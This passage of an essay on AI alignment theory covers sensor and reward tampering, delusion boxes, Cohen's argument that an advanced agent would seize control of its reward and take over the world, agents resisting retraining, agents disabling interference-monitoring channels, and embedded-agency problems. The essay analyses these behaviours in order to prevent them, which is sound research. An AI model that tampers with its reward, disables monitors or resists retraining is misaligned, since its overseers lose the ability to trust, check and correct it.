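This method fails for C. The delusion box can respond to every action just as the real room would in state A, so when the system tries to move the camera, the box shows the sandwich from a new angle. The system now predicts the same future observations for A and C, so φ may give them the same features and therefore the same utility. Taylor and colleagues admit that building a virtual world is a strange way to avoid making a sandwich, but they think a system would be more likely to do it if the real task were very difficult.

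An agent with an accurate, hand-written model would not make this mistake. It would remember unplugging the camera, and its transition model would give it no reason to believe that a sandwich had then appeared. The mistake can arise when φ is learned for prediction, because φ can then drop any fact that no longer affects what the system observes.

### Using the path into the box

Taylor and colleagues' proposed solution is to take the past into account. Let C⁻ be the state just before C, when the system can still leave the virtual world and see that there is no sandwich. C⁻ and A predict different observations after some actions, so φ(C⁻) should be far from φ(A). By the triangle inequality,

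‖φ(C⁻) − φ(A)‖ ≤ ‖φ(C⁻) − φ(C)‖ + ‖φ(C) − φ(A)‖

Suppose the distance on the left is 10. If C had the same features as A, the last term would be 0, and the features would have to jump by at least 10 between C⁻ and C. The proposal rules out such jumps by requiring φ to change slowly. If φ can change by at most 1 per step, φ(C) must be at least 9 away from φ(A), and C gets a much lower utility than A.

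Taylor and colleagues note that slow features had already proved useful in reinforcement learning, but they call the argument only plausible and say it still needs to be formalised and tested. One gap is that the argument covers only the moment of entry. On the next step inside the box, the features could move 1 closer to φ(A), and after ten steps the triangle inequality would no longer keep them apart from φ(A). Good prediction even favours this drift, because remembering the missing sandwich doesn't help the system predict anything in the box.

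The speed limit also applies to real successes. If a person unexpectedly walks in and puts a sandwich down, the features should change by about 10, but a φ that can change by at most 1 per step would take ten steps to register the full change. A designer would need a limit that excludes sudden entry into a delusion box without hiding sudden changes in the room, and the argument doesn't show that one exists.

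### Beliefs about a world the agent may see again

The belief-based rewards in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* have the same problem. Training a model to predict observations encourages it to represent progress on a task only if some possible future observation would reveal that progress, as the grid world with the fake diamonds illustrated.

This reason is stronger when the agent is more likely to see the world again. Suppose the sandwich robot looks at a plate, which is equally likely to be empty or to hold a sandwich, and then tapes a photograph over its camera. If the tape later comes off, a model that hasn't stored what was on the plate gives each possibility a probability of 0.5 and gets 1 bit of surprise, while a model that has stored it gets none. If the tape comes off only one time in 100, storing this information reduces surprise by an average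 of 0.01 bits. If the tape never comes off, storing it doesn't reduce surprise at all, so training doesn't encourage it. The belief state may then contain nothing about the plate for the reward function to use.

But the robot's history still contains the taping. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions* shows that if some fixed policy reliably performs the task, there is a reward function of the whole history that encourages the task and not tampering. This function rewards the agent only as long as the agent has followed that policy. In the grid world, the agent would have to take one step up, one step to the right and then stop. Connecting a delusion box would break the sequence, so the agent would get no reward even if the fake observations never ended. But the paper acknowledges that a designer who could write out the right actions could program the agent to take them directly.

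A more practical option is to reward the agent only when its belief state leaves little doubt that the task is complete. This gives the agent a reason to keep its view clear, provided that its belief state retains a record of how it got the evidence.

The reward function must also continue to match the way the model represents beliefs as the model changes. One model might represent 90% confidence in the first of two states as (0.9, 0.1), and a retrained model might represent it as (0.1, 0.9). The same reward function would then encourage the opposite behaviour. An agent that foresees this may try to prevent the retraining. The paper's solution is for the agent to plan as if it will always choose its actions with its present model, which removes this reason to prevent retraining.

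### The message and what it stands for

In the sandwich example, the designer identifies the goal by pointing to G. Many agents instead have to infer what their designers want from the rewards they receive. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that such an agent can never separate the reward from what the designers sent it to indicate. The agent may conclude that the designers wanted the reward itself to be sent, and no observation can refute this.

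Michael Cohen explains the argument in a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. In his example, a magic box displays a number from 0 to 1 that correctly reports how good the world is. The designers point a camera at the box, and a program reads the number and passes it to the agent as a reward. Under what Cohen calls the *distal* model, the reward equals the number on the box, while under the *proximal* model it equals the number the camera records. Both models fit all the data as long as nothing comes between the box and the camera.

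The agent can test the distal and proximal models by holding up a piece of paper marked "1" in front of the camera when the box displays 0.3. It receives a reward of 1, which refutes the distal model. No such test can restore the distal model, because numbers reach the agent only through the camera. Interfering with the wire behind the camera might refute the proximal model too, but only in favour of a model that places the source of the reward even closer to the agent.

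The argument has six assumptions:

1. The agent is at least as good as a person at forming hypotheses about where its reward comes from. Cohen thinks an agent would need this ability to do well at a series of unfamiliar video games, for example.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information.
3. It doesn't start out thinking that the distal model is far more plausible than the proximal one.
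4. Testing the models is cheap.
5. The agent has enough possible actions that some plan would give it lasting control of its reward. Cohen thinks this would mean taking over the world, since people would otherwise switch the agent off.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent can beat a weaker opponent, such as humanity, at any game that it is possible to win.

If the first four hold, the agent should run the test and adopt the proximal model. If the last two also hold, it should take control of its reward.

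Cohen gives ways in which some of these could fail. An agent that cares only about its next few rewards, for instance, has little reason to experiment. Suppose the box displays 0.6 while the agent does useful work and 0.3 while it holds up the paper. If the agent gives the proximal model a probability of *q* and has *N* rewards left to collect, a one-step test gains 0.4*N* if that model is true and loses 0.3 if the distal model is true. The test is worthwhile when

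0.4N × q > 0.3 × (1 − q)

With 10,000 rewards left, the agent should run the test if *q* is above about 1 in 13,000. With five left, *q* would have to be above 13%.

### Is the distal model really refuted?

The distal model that fails the test has no sensor in it. It equates the reward received with the number on the box, just as the naive heater program equated the reading with the temperature. A better version would include the camera:

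| What the agent thinks its goal is | Predicted reward when the paper shows 1 and the box shows 0.3 | Result of the test |
|---|---|---|
| The number on the box, which the reward always matches | 0.3 | Refuted |
| The number on the box, which the agent learns through a camera that paper can block | 1 | Survives |
| The number that the camera sees | 1 | Survives |

The two remaining explanations make the same predictions about every experiment and differ only in what the reward is for. The agent therefore still can't tell whether the reward is for the message or the referent, but it no longer has evidence against its being the referent.

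The distinction makes no difference to an agent that maximises the reward it expects to receive, since paper marked "1" produces a reward of 1 in either case. It matters to an agent that treats rewards as evidence about its goal. Let *q* now be the probability that its goal is the number the camera sees. No experiment will change *q*. Holding up the paper is worth *q* × 1 + (1 − *q*) × 0.3, and working is worth 0.6, so the agent works if *q* is below about 43%.

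de Font Reaulx, in slides for a 2026 symposium, defends this second way of treating reward by comparing it to vision. A signal from the retina changes our estimate of how far away an object is, but the estimate is about the object and not the retina. Manufactured reward is then like an optical illusion, which an agent can discount once it knows the cause. This works if the agent already takes its goal to be something beyond the signal. It doesn't explain how an agent that learns its goal entirely from the signal would come to do so.

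In the Hear This Idea interview, Cohen also describes a pessimistic agent that could behave well without learning which explanation is right. It judges each plan by the worst result under any model it still finds plausible. In the worst case, holding up the paper is worth 0.3 and working is worth 0.6, so it chooses to work. This requires the agent to keep treating the model with the blocked camera as plausible. It may also reject unfamiliar plans that would have turned out well.

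### Do trained agents want reward?

Alex Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) challenges the assumption that an agent trained with rewards will try to get them. Turner defines a "reward optimizer" as an agent that reliably prefers getting the reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting the reward. For example, one trained to eat pizza would choose the reward over the pizza. Turner argues that reward selects and strengthens behaviour during training but need not become what the agent wants. One of the podcast's hosts compares this to breeding from the best dog in each litter. The dogs get better at a trick over the generations, although no dog learns that anyone is selecting them.

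In 2023, Turner added a note limiting the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust an agent's behaviour directly and do not use a world-model to plan. The essay is therefore a weaker objection to Cohen and colleagues, whose argument concerns agents that form and test hypotheses about their environment.

Cohen replies that an agent facing new tasks has to treat some observation, such as the score in a video game or a user saying "perfect, that's great", as information about what it should be doing. The agent can interfere with any such observation. Cohen accepts that an agent might care only about winning at chess, but he would describe such an agent as having an enormous initial bias towards the distal model. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether an agent leaves training with a fixed goal or continues to learn what its goal is.

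Human evolution looks like a counterexample to Cohen's argument. Evolution selected people for leaving descendants, but few people try to leave as many as they can. Cohen answers that evolution is slow and selects only on what actually happens. It has not had time to adapt people to sperm banks, whereas a learning algorithm with a world-model could train an agent on imagined situations before they arose.

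### Goals learned from labelled examples

Labels can create the same ambiguity as rewards. In *Stable Pointers to Value II*, Abram Demski considers a system that learns from examples what it means to build a bridge. If the system learns to classify its camera images, it can get a positive classification by playing a video of bridge-building in front of the camera. The trainers can add examples of such tricks, labeled as negative, but they can't think of every trick in advance.

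A better method is to have the system learn a world-model by prediction alone, then learn a classifier that takes that model's states as input. The system might then reject an unfamiliar trick for the right reason, namely that nobody has built a bridge. If the world-model changes, the designer can retrain the classifier on the original examples, which would deal with the reversed belief states described above.

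Demski objects that another hypothesis will always fit the labels at least as well as the intended one. Under that hypothesis, "building a bridge" means being one of the situations that people recorded for this particular system and labelled as positive. Demski stresses that this is different from being a situation that people *would* label as positive.

Suppose people label 1,000 situations and make 20 mistakes, such as calling a pier a bridge. The intended meaning matches 980 of the labels, and the rival matches all 1,000. If the system assumes an error rate of 2%, the probability of all the labels is 0.98⁹⁸⁰ × 0.02²⁰, or about 2⁻¹⁴¹, under the intended meaning and 1 under the rival.

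More examples will never rule out Demski's rival, because no trainer can supply a positive example that nobody has labelled as positive. This makes the problem different from the ordinary overfitting that a commenter on the essay asks about, in which a system learns the piano in a green room and concludes that the room must be green. A trainer can correct that mistake with an example in a red room. An agent that adopted Demski's rival might try to control the recording and labelling instead of building bridges. Taylor and colleagues' goal state G has a similar problem, since it is also a state in which a person has just shown the system a sandwich.

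Demski's remedy is to have people evaluate the system's hypotheses as well as its examples. In one version, the system makes up situations and asks people to classify them. Some take place in imaginary worlds where bridges exist but nobody records or labels anything. These situations can count as bridge-building under the intended meaning but not under the rival one. This works only if the classifier uses only information from the imagined world, because people in the real world still have to label the description.

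The drawback is that the system must describe the states of its learned world-model in terms that people understand. If a state is a list of thousands of unlabelled numbers, this is hard in itself, and Demski compares it to opening Pandora's box. He also says he isn't sure exactly how the method should work.

### Whether simplicity can favour the real world

When two hypotheses predict the same observations, only the agent's prior can favour one of them. A *simplicity prior* gives less probability to hypotheses that take longer to describe, usually halving the probability for each extra bit.

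A prior that gives shorter descriptions more probability can favour the real world over some perfect fakes. If the agent has always lived in a simulation of an ordinary world, a full description has to include both the simulated world and the computer running it. If the computer adds 20 bits to the description, an ordinary world is about a million times as probable as the simulation, and no later observation will reduce that advantage.

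False surroundings only have to produce the agent's observations, and a program that does this directly may be shorter than a description of a world that would produce them. If a thermometer had only ever displayed "warm", a box that always displays "warm" would be a simpler explanation than a room with walls, weather and a heater.

Preferring the simpler model helps more in state C, where the system set up the fake itself, as long as it remembers doing so. A model in which unplugging a camera leaves the room unchanged is simpler than one with a special rule that makes a sandwich appear.

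Whether the distal or the proximal model is simpler depends on the task. Cohen expects a chess-playing agent to favour the distal model, because "I get a reward for winning" is much simpler than a theory about the Earth and a computer that runs chess games. In the earlier example, with 10,000 rewards left, the agent would not test the proximal model if the distal model's description were about 14 bits shorter. Each doubling of the number of rewards would require one more bit. But an agent that works in the physical world may need a detailed model of cameras and computers anyway, in which case the proximal model adds little to the length of the description.

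Designers might try to make the proximal model more complicated. For example, they could put false numbers in front of the camera during training and press a button to tell the agent to ignore those rewards. The distal model would stay the same, while the proximal model would need an exception for when someone presses the button. Cohen would like to see research on whether enough such changes could stop an agent from considering the proximal model at all. But a single general exception, for any reward that the designers mark as invalid, could cover all of these changes.

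In the bridge example, the description of the intended meaning would have to be at least 141 bits shorter than the rival's to make up for the 20 mistakes. With perfect labels, the two would fit equally well and the shorter description would win. That could still be the rival's, since it only has to specify a set of records, which may take fewer bits than explaining what a bridge is.

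## The sensor, the model and the agent as parts of one world

The formulas so far have all assumed a boundary between the sensor and the agent's beliefs and calculations. The sensor can freeze or drift, but its readings cross the boundary intact. If the thermometer delivers "cold", the program receives "cold", stores it correctly and applies Bayes' rule without error. In Cartesian world models, the *observe* function carries readings across this boundary.

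A real heater program has no such protection. It runs on a chip a few centimetres from the thermometer, and the damp that corrodes the thermometer's contacts can also corrupt the memory that holds the program's predictions.

*Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of the problems this causes, illustrates the difference with two characters. Alexei is playing a video game, which he sees only through a screen and affects only through a controller. He can hold every possible game in his head, and he never has to think about himself because he isn't in the game. Emmy is "playing real life". She is part of the world she is trying to change, smaller than that world, and made of the same kind of parts. An agent in Emmy's position is called *embedded*.

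### AIXI and the anvil

AIXI, Marcus Hutter's ideal agent, is the standard mathematical model of an agent like Alexei. Each of its hypotheses is a program *q* that takes AIXI's actions as input and prints its observations and rewards. AIXI discards every program whose output has differed from what it received. It gives each remaining program a weight w(q) proportional to 2^(−ℓ(q)), where ℓ(q) is the program's length in bits. The value of a plan is then

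V(plan) = Σ w(q) × R(q, plan)

where R is the total reward that *q* prints if AIXI follows the plan.

These hypotheses can describe broken sensors very well. If a camera freezes on one image, some program simulates the world, the camera and the fault, and outputs that image. Defenders of AIXI point out that it can learn about any change to its sensors that a program can describe.

But no program on the list describes AIXI itself. AIXI is uncomputable and all its hypotheses are computable, so no evidence could convince it that a machine in the room is running AIXI. Under every hypothesis, the observations also continue forever. Critics therefore imagine AIXI in a robot body, dropping an anvil on its own computer to see what happens. Adding programs that stop would not help much. If the instruction to stop takes ten extra bits, a program that stops when the anvil lands starts out about a thousand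 times less probable than one that continues, and AIXI has never seen its observations stop.

The best reply is that AIXI doesn't need the concept of its own death. It can treat destruction as a black screen with the lowest possible reward, and its designers can teach it to avoid anvils by giving it low rewards when it approaches one. In *The problem with AIXI*, a commenter adds the case of an AIXI agent that runs on several machines in different places. When someone destroys one, the agent can no longer see or act there. The commenter suggests that the agent could learn from such losses to behave sensibly about losing all its machines.

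This is a good answer for damage that cuts off the agent's inputs, since AIXI can represent missing inputs. It doesn't cover damage that changes the agent's calculation but not its inputs. AIXI evaluates each plan assuming that it will keep choosing actions by the same formula from an accurate record of its history. The commenter sets aside such cases, including the agent cutting the cables between its machines.

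*Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence* (2023) criticises the boundary for a different reason. Software's performance depends on the machine that interprets it, so a claim about the software alone is subjective. AIXI is optimal only relative to a chosen universal Turing machine, an abstract computer that can run any program. That choice determines which programs are short. On some machines, a program for a fake room would be shorter than one for a real room, so AIXI, which favours shorter programs, would start out believing the room was fake.

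### Linking physical events to readings

An engineer who opened the heater program's box would find voltages on wires and charges in memory cells, but nothing labelled "cold". If the program's hypotheses describe the physical world, including the box, it also needs a hypothesis about which physical events count as the program receiving a "cold" reading. The AI safety writer Rob Bensinger calls this a *bridge hypothesis*. *Embedded Agency* describes such an agent as having three separate components: what it knows about itself by introspection, its hypotheses about the universe, and a bridge between the two.

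Bensinger's example is an agent called Cai, which sees colours in groups of four. One group is cyan, yellow, yellow, magenta, and the next is cyan, yellow, yellow, yellow. Cai supposes that it is the central tile in a three-by-three grid, that each tile is white, grey or black, and that the tiles change according to fixed local laws. Only the four tiles that share a side with Cai can affect it directly, so it guesses that each group of colours shows the tiles to its south, west, north and east.

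Cai considers two detailed hypotheses. Under Hypothesis A, black tiles look cyan, white tiles look yellow and grey tiles look magenta. This bridge is simple, but it requires complicated laws for the tiles. Hypothesis B has a more complicated bridge and simpler laws. Both fit everything Cai has seen, but they differ on the present state of the grid and the colours Cai will see next.

Suppose A needs 60 bits for its laws and 10 for its bridge, while B needs 35 and 30. If Cai's prior depends on the total length, B starts out 2⁵, or 32, times as probable as A. If the prior counted only the laws, B would be 2²⁵, or about 34 million, times as probable. If it counted only the bridge, A would be about a million times as probable as B.

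Ignoring either part leads to absurd results. If complicated bridges carry no penalty, the universe could be a single apricot, with a separate rule linking each of its atoms to some experience. If only the simplest bridges are allowed, the world has to consist of objects shaped like the agent's own perceptions. The heater program that treats its readings as facts makes roughly the second mistake.

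The observation model covers the thermometer and perhaps its cable. A bridge hypothesis extends it to the last step, in which a charge in memory becomes a reading that the program uses. An agent that is unsure of this hypothesis can consider whether its own input circuit has swapped "warm" and "cold".

A designer could avoid the problem by programming the agent to be completely certain of the correct bridge. This works for a thermostat whose circuit diagram is available and whose hardware never changes. But if someone replaces the chip with one that uses the opposite voltages, the agent's initial certainty prevents it from correcting its bridge.

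A stronger reply is that AIXI's hypotheses can already contain bridges. A program can simulate a physical world, locate a particular camera in it and print what that camera sends. The program's length includes both the physical laws and the bridge, and AIXI can compare different bridges like any other hypotheses. This largely answers the objection for readings from an intact machine. But if the machine is destroyed in the simulation, the rule that locates the camera no longer finds one, and what the program prints next depends on arbitrary details of how the rule is written. The rule also doesn't identify which physical events are AIXI's own calculations.

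### A model smaller than the world

A set of hypotheses is *realizable* if the process that produces the observations has some probability in the agent's prior. Many guarantees about Bayesian learning assume this. An embedded agent usually can't meet the assumption, because its model has to fit inside a small part of the world it describes.

An agent can contain at least a partial model of itself. Programmers can use a standard technique, called a quine, to write a program that contains a complete description of its own source code. But the description leaves out the current contents of memory and the voltages in the circuits, which are what hardware faults change. A memory of a million bits can't hold an exact record of a million arbitrary bits and also hold anything else.

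Hutter's computable version of AIXI, for example, considers only programs up to a maximum length. It is longer than that maximum, so it never considers itself. With a maximum of 1,000 bits, it would also have to consider about 10³⁰¹ programs at every step.

An agent could in principle have a short, exact description of the world and still be unable to use it. Suppose the heater program has the laws of physics and the thermometer's full circuit diagram. These may determine how often the display freezes in damp weather, but the program still has to calculate that frequency. *Embedded Agency* calls uncertainty about the consequences of one's own beliefs *logical uncertainty*. Bayes' rule requires a value for P(o | s, h) and doesn't cover the case where the agent is still calculating it.

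A Bayesian agent can predict well even if all its hypotheses are false, which is the best reply to the loss of realizability. If a hypothesis has prior probability *p*, the agent's probability for any run of readings is at least *p* times the probability under that hypothesis. Taking logarithms shows that the agent's total surprise exceeds the hypothesis's by at most log₂(1/*p*) bits. If *p* is 1 in 1,000, the difference is at most 10 bits, however long the agent runs.

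This guarantee covers predictions of readings, but an agent with an outcome-based goal needs to know about the room. *Embedded Agency* warns that without realizability, the agent's probabilities may oscillate forever or fail to match actual frequencies, and its estimates of hidden variables, such as a sensor's status, may be bad.

Suppose that a damaged thermometer reads "warm" or "cold" at random, half the time each. The program's model allows only two statuses for a damaged thermometer, and neither is correct here. They are "biased cold", which reads "warm" a third of the time, and "biased warm", which reads "warm" two thirds of the time. Each "warm" reading doubles the odds of "biased warm", and each "cold" reading halves them. If the program starts with even odds, it assigns over 99% probability to one status once one kind of reading is seven ahead of the other, which takes 49 readings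 on average. Because the readings favor neither status in the long run, the program will assign over 99% probability to each of them again and again for as long as the readings continue.

The program could discover this by comparing its surprise with the surprise it expects. Under either status it should expect an average of 0.92 bits per reading, but the random readings average 1.08. After about 70 readings, the excess would typically reach three standard deviations. An excess that large would mean that no status on the list was right, rather than that the thermometer was biased. An agent that only compares its hypotheses with one another can't reach that conclusion.

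A designer could fix this failure by letting the bias take any value from 0 to 1, and the program would then settle on the right answer. But if a thermometer read "warm" 5 times, "cold" 25 times, "warm" 125 times and so on, the improved model's estimate of the bias would swing between about 5/6 and 1/6 forever. The designer could add that pattern to the model too, but somebody could then find another that makes it fail.

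An agent's model can also affect the thing it describes. *Embedded Agency* gives the example of a map of a road under construction, where the builders can see the map and will build the road differently to prove it wrong. The heater program faces a similar problem if an intruder can read its plans. The program has two thermometers and can inspect one each night, and the intruder tampers with the other. Any plan that fixes which thermometer to inspect fails every time. If the program picks one at random at the last moment, it catches the intruder half the time.

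Reflective oracles, a mathematical construction by Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, use randomness in a similar way. They answer questions about what other programs will do, including programs that consult the same oracle, and answer randomly where a definite answer would cause a contradiction. Researchers have used them to define a version of AIXI that can include agents like itself among its hypotheses. This solves the problem of self-reference, but the agent still needs unlimited computing power, so the result doesn't show how a program on a small chip should reason about the chip.

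### Who checks the checker

A mismatch detector compares a reading with a stored prediction, and either can be wrong. In the winter-weekend example, the program predicted 4 °C and the thermometer read 12 °C. In binary, 12 is 1100 and 4 is 0100, so a single flipped bit in memory could turn a correct prediction of 12 into a prediction of 4. The residual would be the same 8 °C, and the program would reject correct readings.

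As a remedy, Yudkowsky considers a second channel that reports interference with the first. Suppose the designers of the picture-seeking robot add such a channel to its camera, and the robot now values a picture of a sandwich only if the new channel reports no interference. The robot can tape a photograph over the lens and then disable the new channel. If the designers add a third channel to protect the second, the robot can disable that too, because no channel monitors the last one in the chain, however long the chain is.

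The same regress limits protection against accidents. Suppose a thermometer has a 1% chance of failing. A monitor always reports the failure unless the monitor is stuck on "all clear", which also has a 1% chance. Further monitors with the same reliability each watch the one before, and all these failures are independent. But a memory fault, which has a 1 in 10,000 chance, corrupts the temperature readings and makes the program record every monitor's report as "all clear".

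| Number of monitors | Chance of an unnoticed fault |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.01% |
| 1 | 0.02% |
| 2 | 0.0101% |
| 3 | 0.0100% |

The first monitor is well worth having, and the second halves the remaining risk. After that, nearly all the risk comes from the memory fault, which more monitors can't reduce.

In practice, engineers run each calculation on several separate computers and take a majority vote, instead of having the program reason about its own memory. If each of three computers is wrong one time in 1,000, and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong about three times in a million. The program can then treat its own calculations as reliable, much as people do with arithmetic.

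This reply is convincing for accidental faults, but it has the same weaknesses as redundant sensors. Three computers that run the same faulty code will agree on a wrong answer, and an intruder who can alter the device that counts their votes doesn't need to alter the computers. The chain of checks has to end in some component that nothing checks, just as an agent has to start with some default trust in its senses. A designer can still choose that component, and a simple vote counter in a locked case is a better choice than a large program connected to the internet.

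An agent can also separate trust in its reasoning method from trust in the hardware that runs it. Logical induction, an algorithm for assigning probabilities to mathematical claims, eventually comes to trust its own future conclusions. This trust covers only the conclusions the algorithm would reach if it ran correctly, so it doesn't extend to a number that a cosmic ray has changed in the computer's memory. The distinction helps an agent decide what to believe about a damaged successor, unless the damage has already reached the program that draws the distinction.

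### Treating a reading as certain

When an agent conditions on a reading by Bayes' rule, it permanently assigns probability 1 to having received that reading. Critics call this the *dogmatism of perception*. If the agent later learns that its memory was faulty at the time, ordinary conditioning cannot lower that probability unless its model distinguishes the reading from the record of it.

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey rejected this requirement. His *radical probabilism*, as *Radical probabilism and Bayesian conditioning* explains, denies that a change of belief is justified only if the agent has learned something for certain. Suppose an experience directly changes the probabilities of some mutually exclusive possibilities E₁, E₂ and so on, which between them cover every case, to new values x₁, x₂ and so on. Jeffrey's rule for any other proposition A is

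P_new(A) = Σ P_old(A | Eᵢ) × xᵢ

The rule requires *rigidity*, which means that the experience leaves the conditional probabilities P(A | Eᵢ) unchanged. If one of the xᵢ is 1, the rule reduces to ordinary conditioning.

Suppose the heater program receives a garbled message from the thermometer, and is 70% sure that the message was "cold" and 30% sure that it was "warm". In the first worked example, where the room had an 80% chance of being warm, a clear "cold" reading made the probability of a cold room 0.82, and a clear "warm" reading would have made it 0.03. Jeffrey's rule now gives a probability of 0.7 × 0.82 + 0.3 × 0.03, or about 0.58, that the room is cold.

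The rule doesn't specify where the 70% comes from. The program may have started with a 22% expectation of a "cold" reading, which the garbled message then raised to 70%. Or the 70% may describe only the message, which would look like this 7 times in 10 if the thermometer had sent "cold" and 3 times in 10 if it had sent "warm". In that case, the program should multiply its earlier odds of a "cold" reading by 7/3, which gives a 40% probability that the message said "cold". The probability of a cold room is then 0.34 instead of 0.58.

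Schwarz calls this the *input problem* and reports that the philosopher Rudolf Carnap raised it with Jeffrey in 1957. In one of his examples, someone glances at a tablecloth in poor light, and their confidence that it is green rises from 30% to 60%. A second glance from the same place should hardly change this, because it provides almost no new information. A glance from a different angle should count for more. But the 60% figure doesn't show which view the person has already had, so a rule that uses only that figure and the new experience can't determine how much the second glance should count.

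An agent that updates by Jeffrey's rule can also miss a faulty sensor. In *Updating, undermining, and perceptual learning* (Miller, 2016), a father doesn't know whether his daughter's new bike is green, or whether he is on a drug that distorts his colour vision. At first, neither question bears on the other. Once the bike looks green to him, any evidence that he is on the drug should make him less sure that it is green.

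Suppose he starts with a 50% chance that the bike is green and a 10% chance that he is on the drug. He judges the colour correctly 95% of the time without the drug, and sees green or another colour at random with it. If the bike looks green to him, the probability that it is green should rise to about 90%. If he then learns that he took the drug, that probability should return to 50%.

Suppose he applies Jeffrey's rule to the two possibilities "green" and "not green". The rule raises the probability of "green" to 0.9 but keeps the probability of the drug given each colour at 10%. The colour and the drug therefore remain independent, so the probability of "green" stays at 0.9 when he learns about the drug. He can avoid this by applying the rule to all four combinations of colour and drug, but he then needs a new probability for each combination, which the rule doesn't supply. He can get these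 probabilities from the joint update over states and sensor statuses.

A defender of ordinary conditioning can therefore reply that the agent should be certain of less. If the message may be garbled, the agent should condition on the signal as it arrives and include the cable in its observation model. Schwarz's "imaginary" propositions work in this way. Suppose a robot gives a probability of 1/3 each to a cloth being red, green or blue, and expects a particular signal with probability 1/4 if the cloth is green and 1/8 if it is red or blue. When the robot receives the signal, it raises its probability for green to 1/2. It also expects the same signal if it looks again from the same place, so a second look changes very little. The robot is certain only that it received the signal, and it needs no beliefs about the electronics that carried it.

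This is probably the best approach for most machines. An engineer has to choose a point at which electrical signals become data, and even a program that accepts uncertain inputs has to receive them in some definite form. Jeffrey objects that people, at least, have no such point. The retina processes light before it sends anything to the brain, the optic nerve adds noise, and later stages process the result again. The objection applies to machines when the storage or calculation after the chosen point is also unreliable. Moving the point of certainty further inwards helps, but each move enlarges the model, and the point never reaches the program that performs the update.

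Jeffrey's rule lets an agent be unsure of a reading but takes the degree of uncertainty as given. Abram Demski wants to go further and have a system learn at every level. It would learn about the world from feedback, how to interpret that feedback, and how to judge its interpretations. Feedback at every level would be open to revision. A teacher could tell the system that it has been trusting garbled messages too much, and the system could treat that advice as evidence rather than an order.

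Such a system still has to run some definite procedure at any moment, so the regress of monitors remains. Its advantage is that no single mistake is permanent, but bad advice can change how the system interprets all later advice, including attempts to correct it.

### Agents that model themselves

Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, drop the assumption that the agent's calculations are safe from its environment. They define a measure of intelligence for an agent that its environment computes, can modify, and limits in space and time. An agent whose surroundings corrupt its memory will therefore score badly. But *Embedded Agency* objects that the definition relies on a highly intelligent designer who views the world from outside and chooses which agent to put in it. The measure can rank a robust program above a fragile one, but it does not show how either should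 reason about a suspicious sensor reading.

Hibbard's later work on *self-modelling agents* is closer to a method. Such an agent learns to predict the values of its actions from a record of how its earlier actions turned out. It doesn't have to assume that it will always calculate as it does now. For example, if the heater program makes worse decisions whenever its chip overheats, the record will show lower values after actions that heat the chip, and the program can learn to avoid those actions. The agent can therefore represent some faults on its own side of the boundary. But it can learn only from faults that it survives, and the record is stored in the same vulnerable memory.

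A 2026 proposal defines an embedded agent's goals through a *generative self-model*, a model that can generate the agent's own behaviour as well as events around it. This could help with the sensor problem because one model could contain the room, the thermometer and the program's response to the reading, so a goal could refer to the room rather than the response. The model would still have to represent the room and the response separately, and a perfectly faked reading would provide no basis for separating them.

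Infra-Bayesian physicalism, a mathematical theory by the AI safety researcher Vanessa Kosoy, removes the boundary between agent and world from the agent's hypotheses. An infra-Bayesian agent uses a set of probability distributions instead of a single one, and judges each plan by its worst expected result across the set. A hypothesis can therefore describe some features of the world and leave the rest open, so the agent doesn't need a complete and correct description of its sensor.

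Suppose the heater program has only a range for the chance that the thermometer is stuck, from 1% to 30%. Relying on the reading is worth 1 if the thermometer works and 0 if it is stuck. Asking a person to check the room is worth 0.8 either way. In the worst case, a 30% chance, relying on the reading is worth only 0.7 on average, so the program asks a person. With a single estimate of 10%, it would have relied on the reading, because doing so would be worth 0.9 on average.

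The "physicalism" part deals with the bridge. Each hypothesis covers both the physical world and the results of computations, and a construction called the *bridge transform* determines which computations the world is running. The agent's own program is one of them. Receiving a "cold" reading means that the world runs that program on a history ending in "cold". A broken thermometer, a loose cable and a corrupted memory are therefore physical processes that can affect which history the program runs on, and the theory needs no special channel that delivers readings intact.

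This proposal comes closest of the group to addressing both the missing bridge and the incomplete list of hypotheses. It is also the furthest from use, because it is a theory of ideal reasoning and not an algorithm for a small chip. In its original form, it requires the agent's goals to depend on which computations are running. A designer who wanted a warm room would have to define that goal through computations, such as those in the brains of the people who live there.
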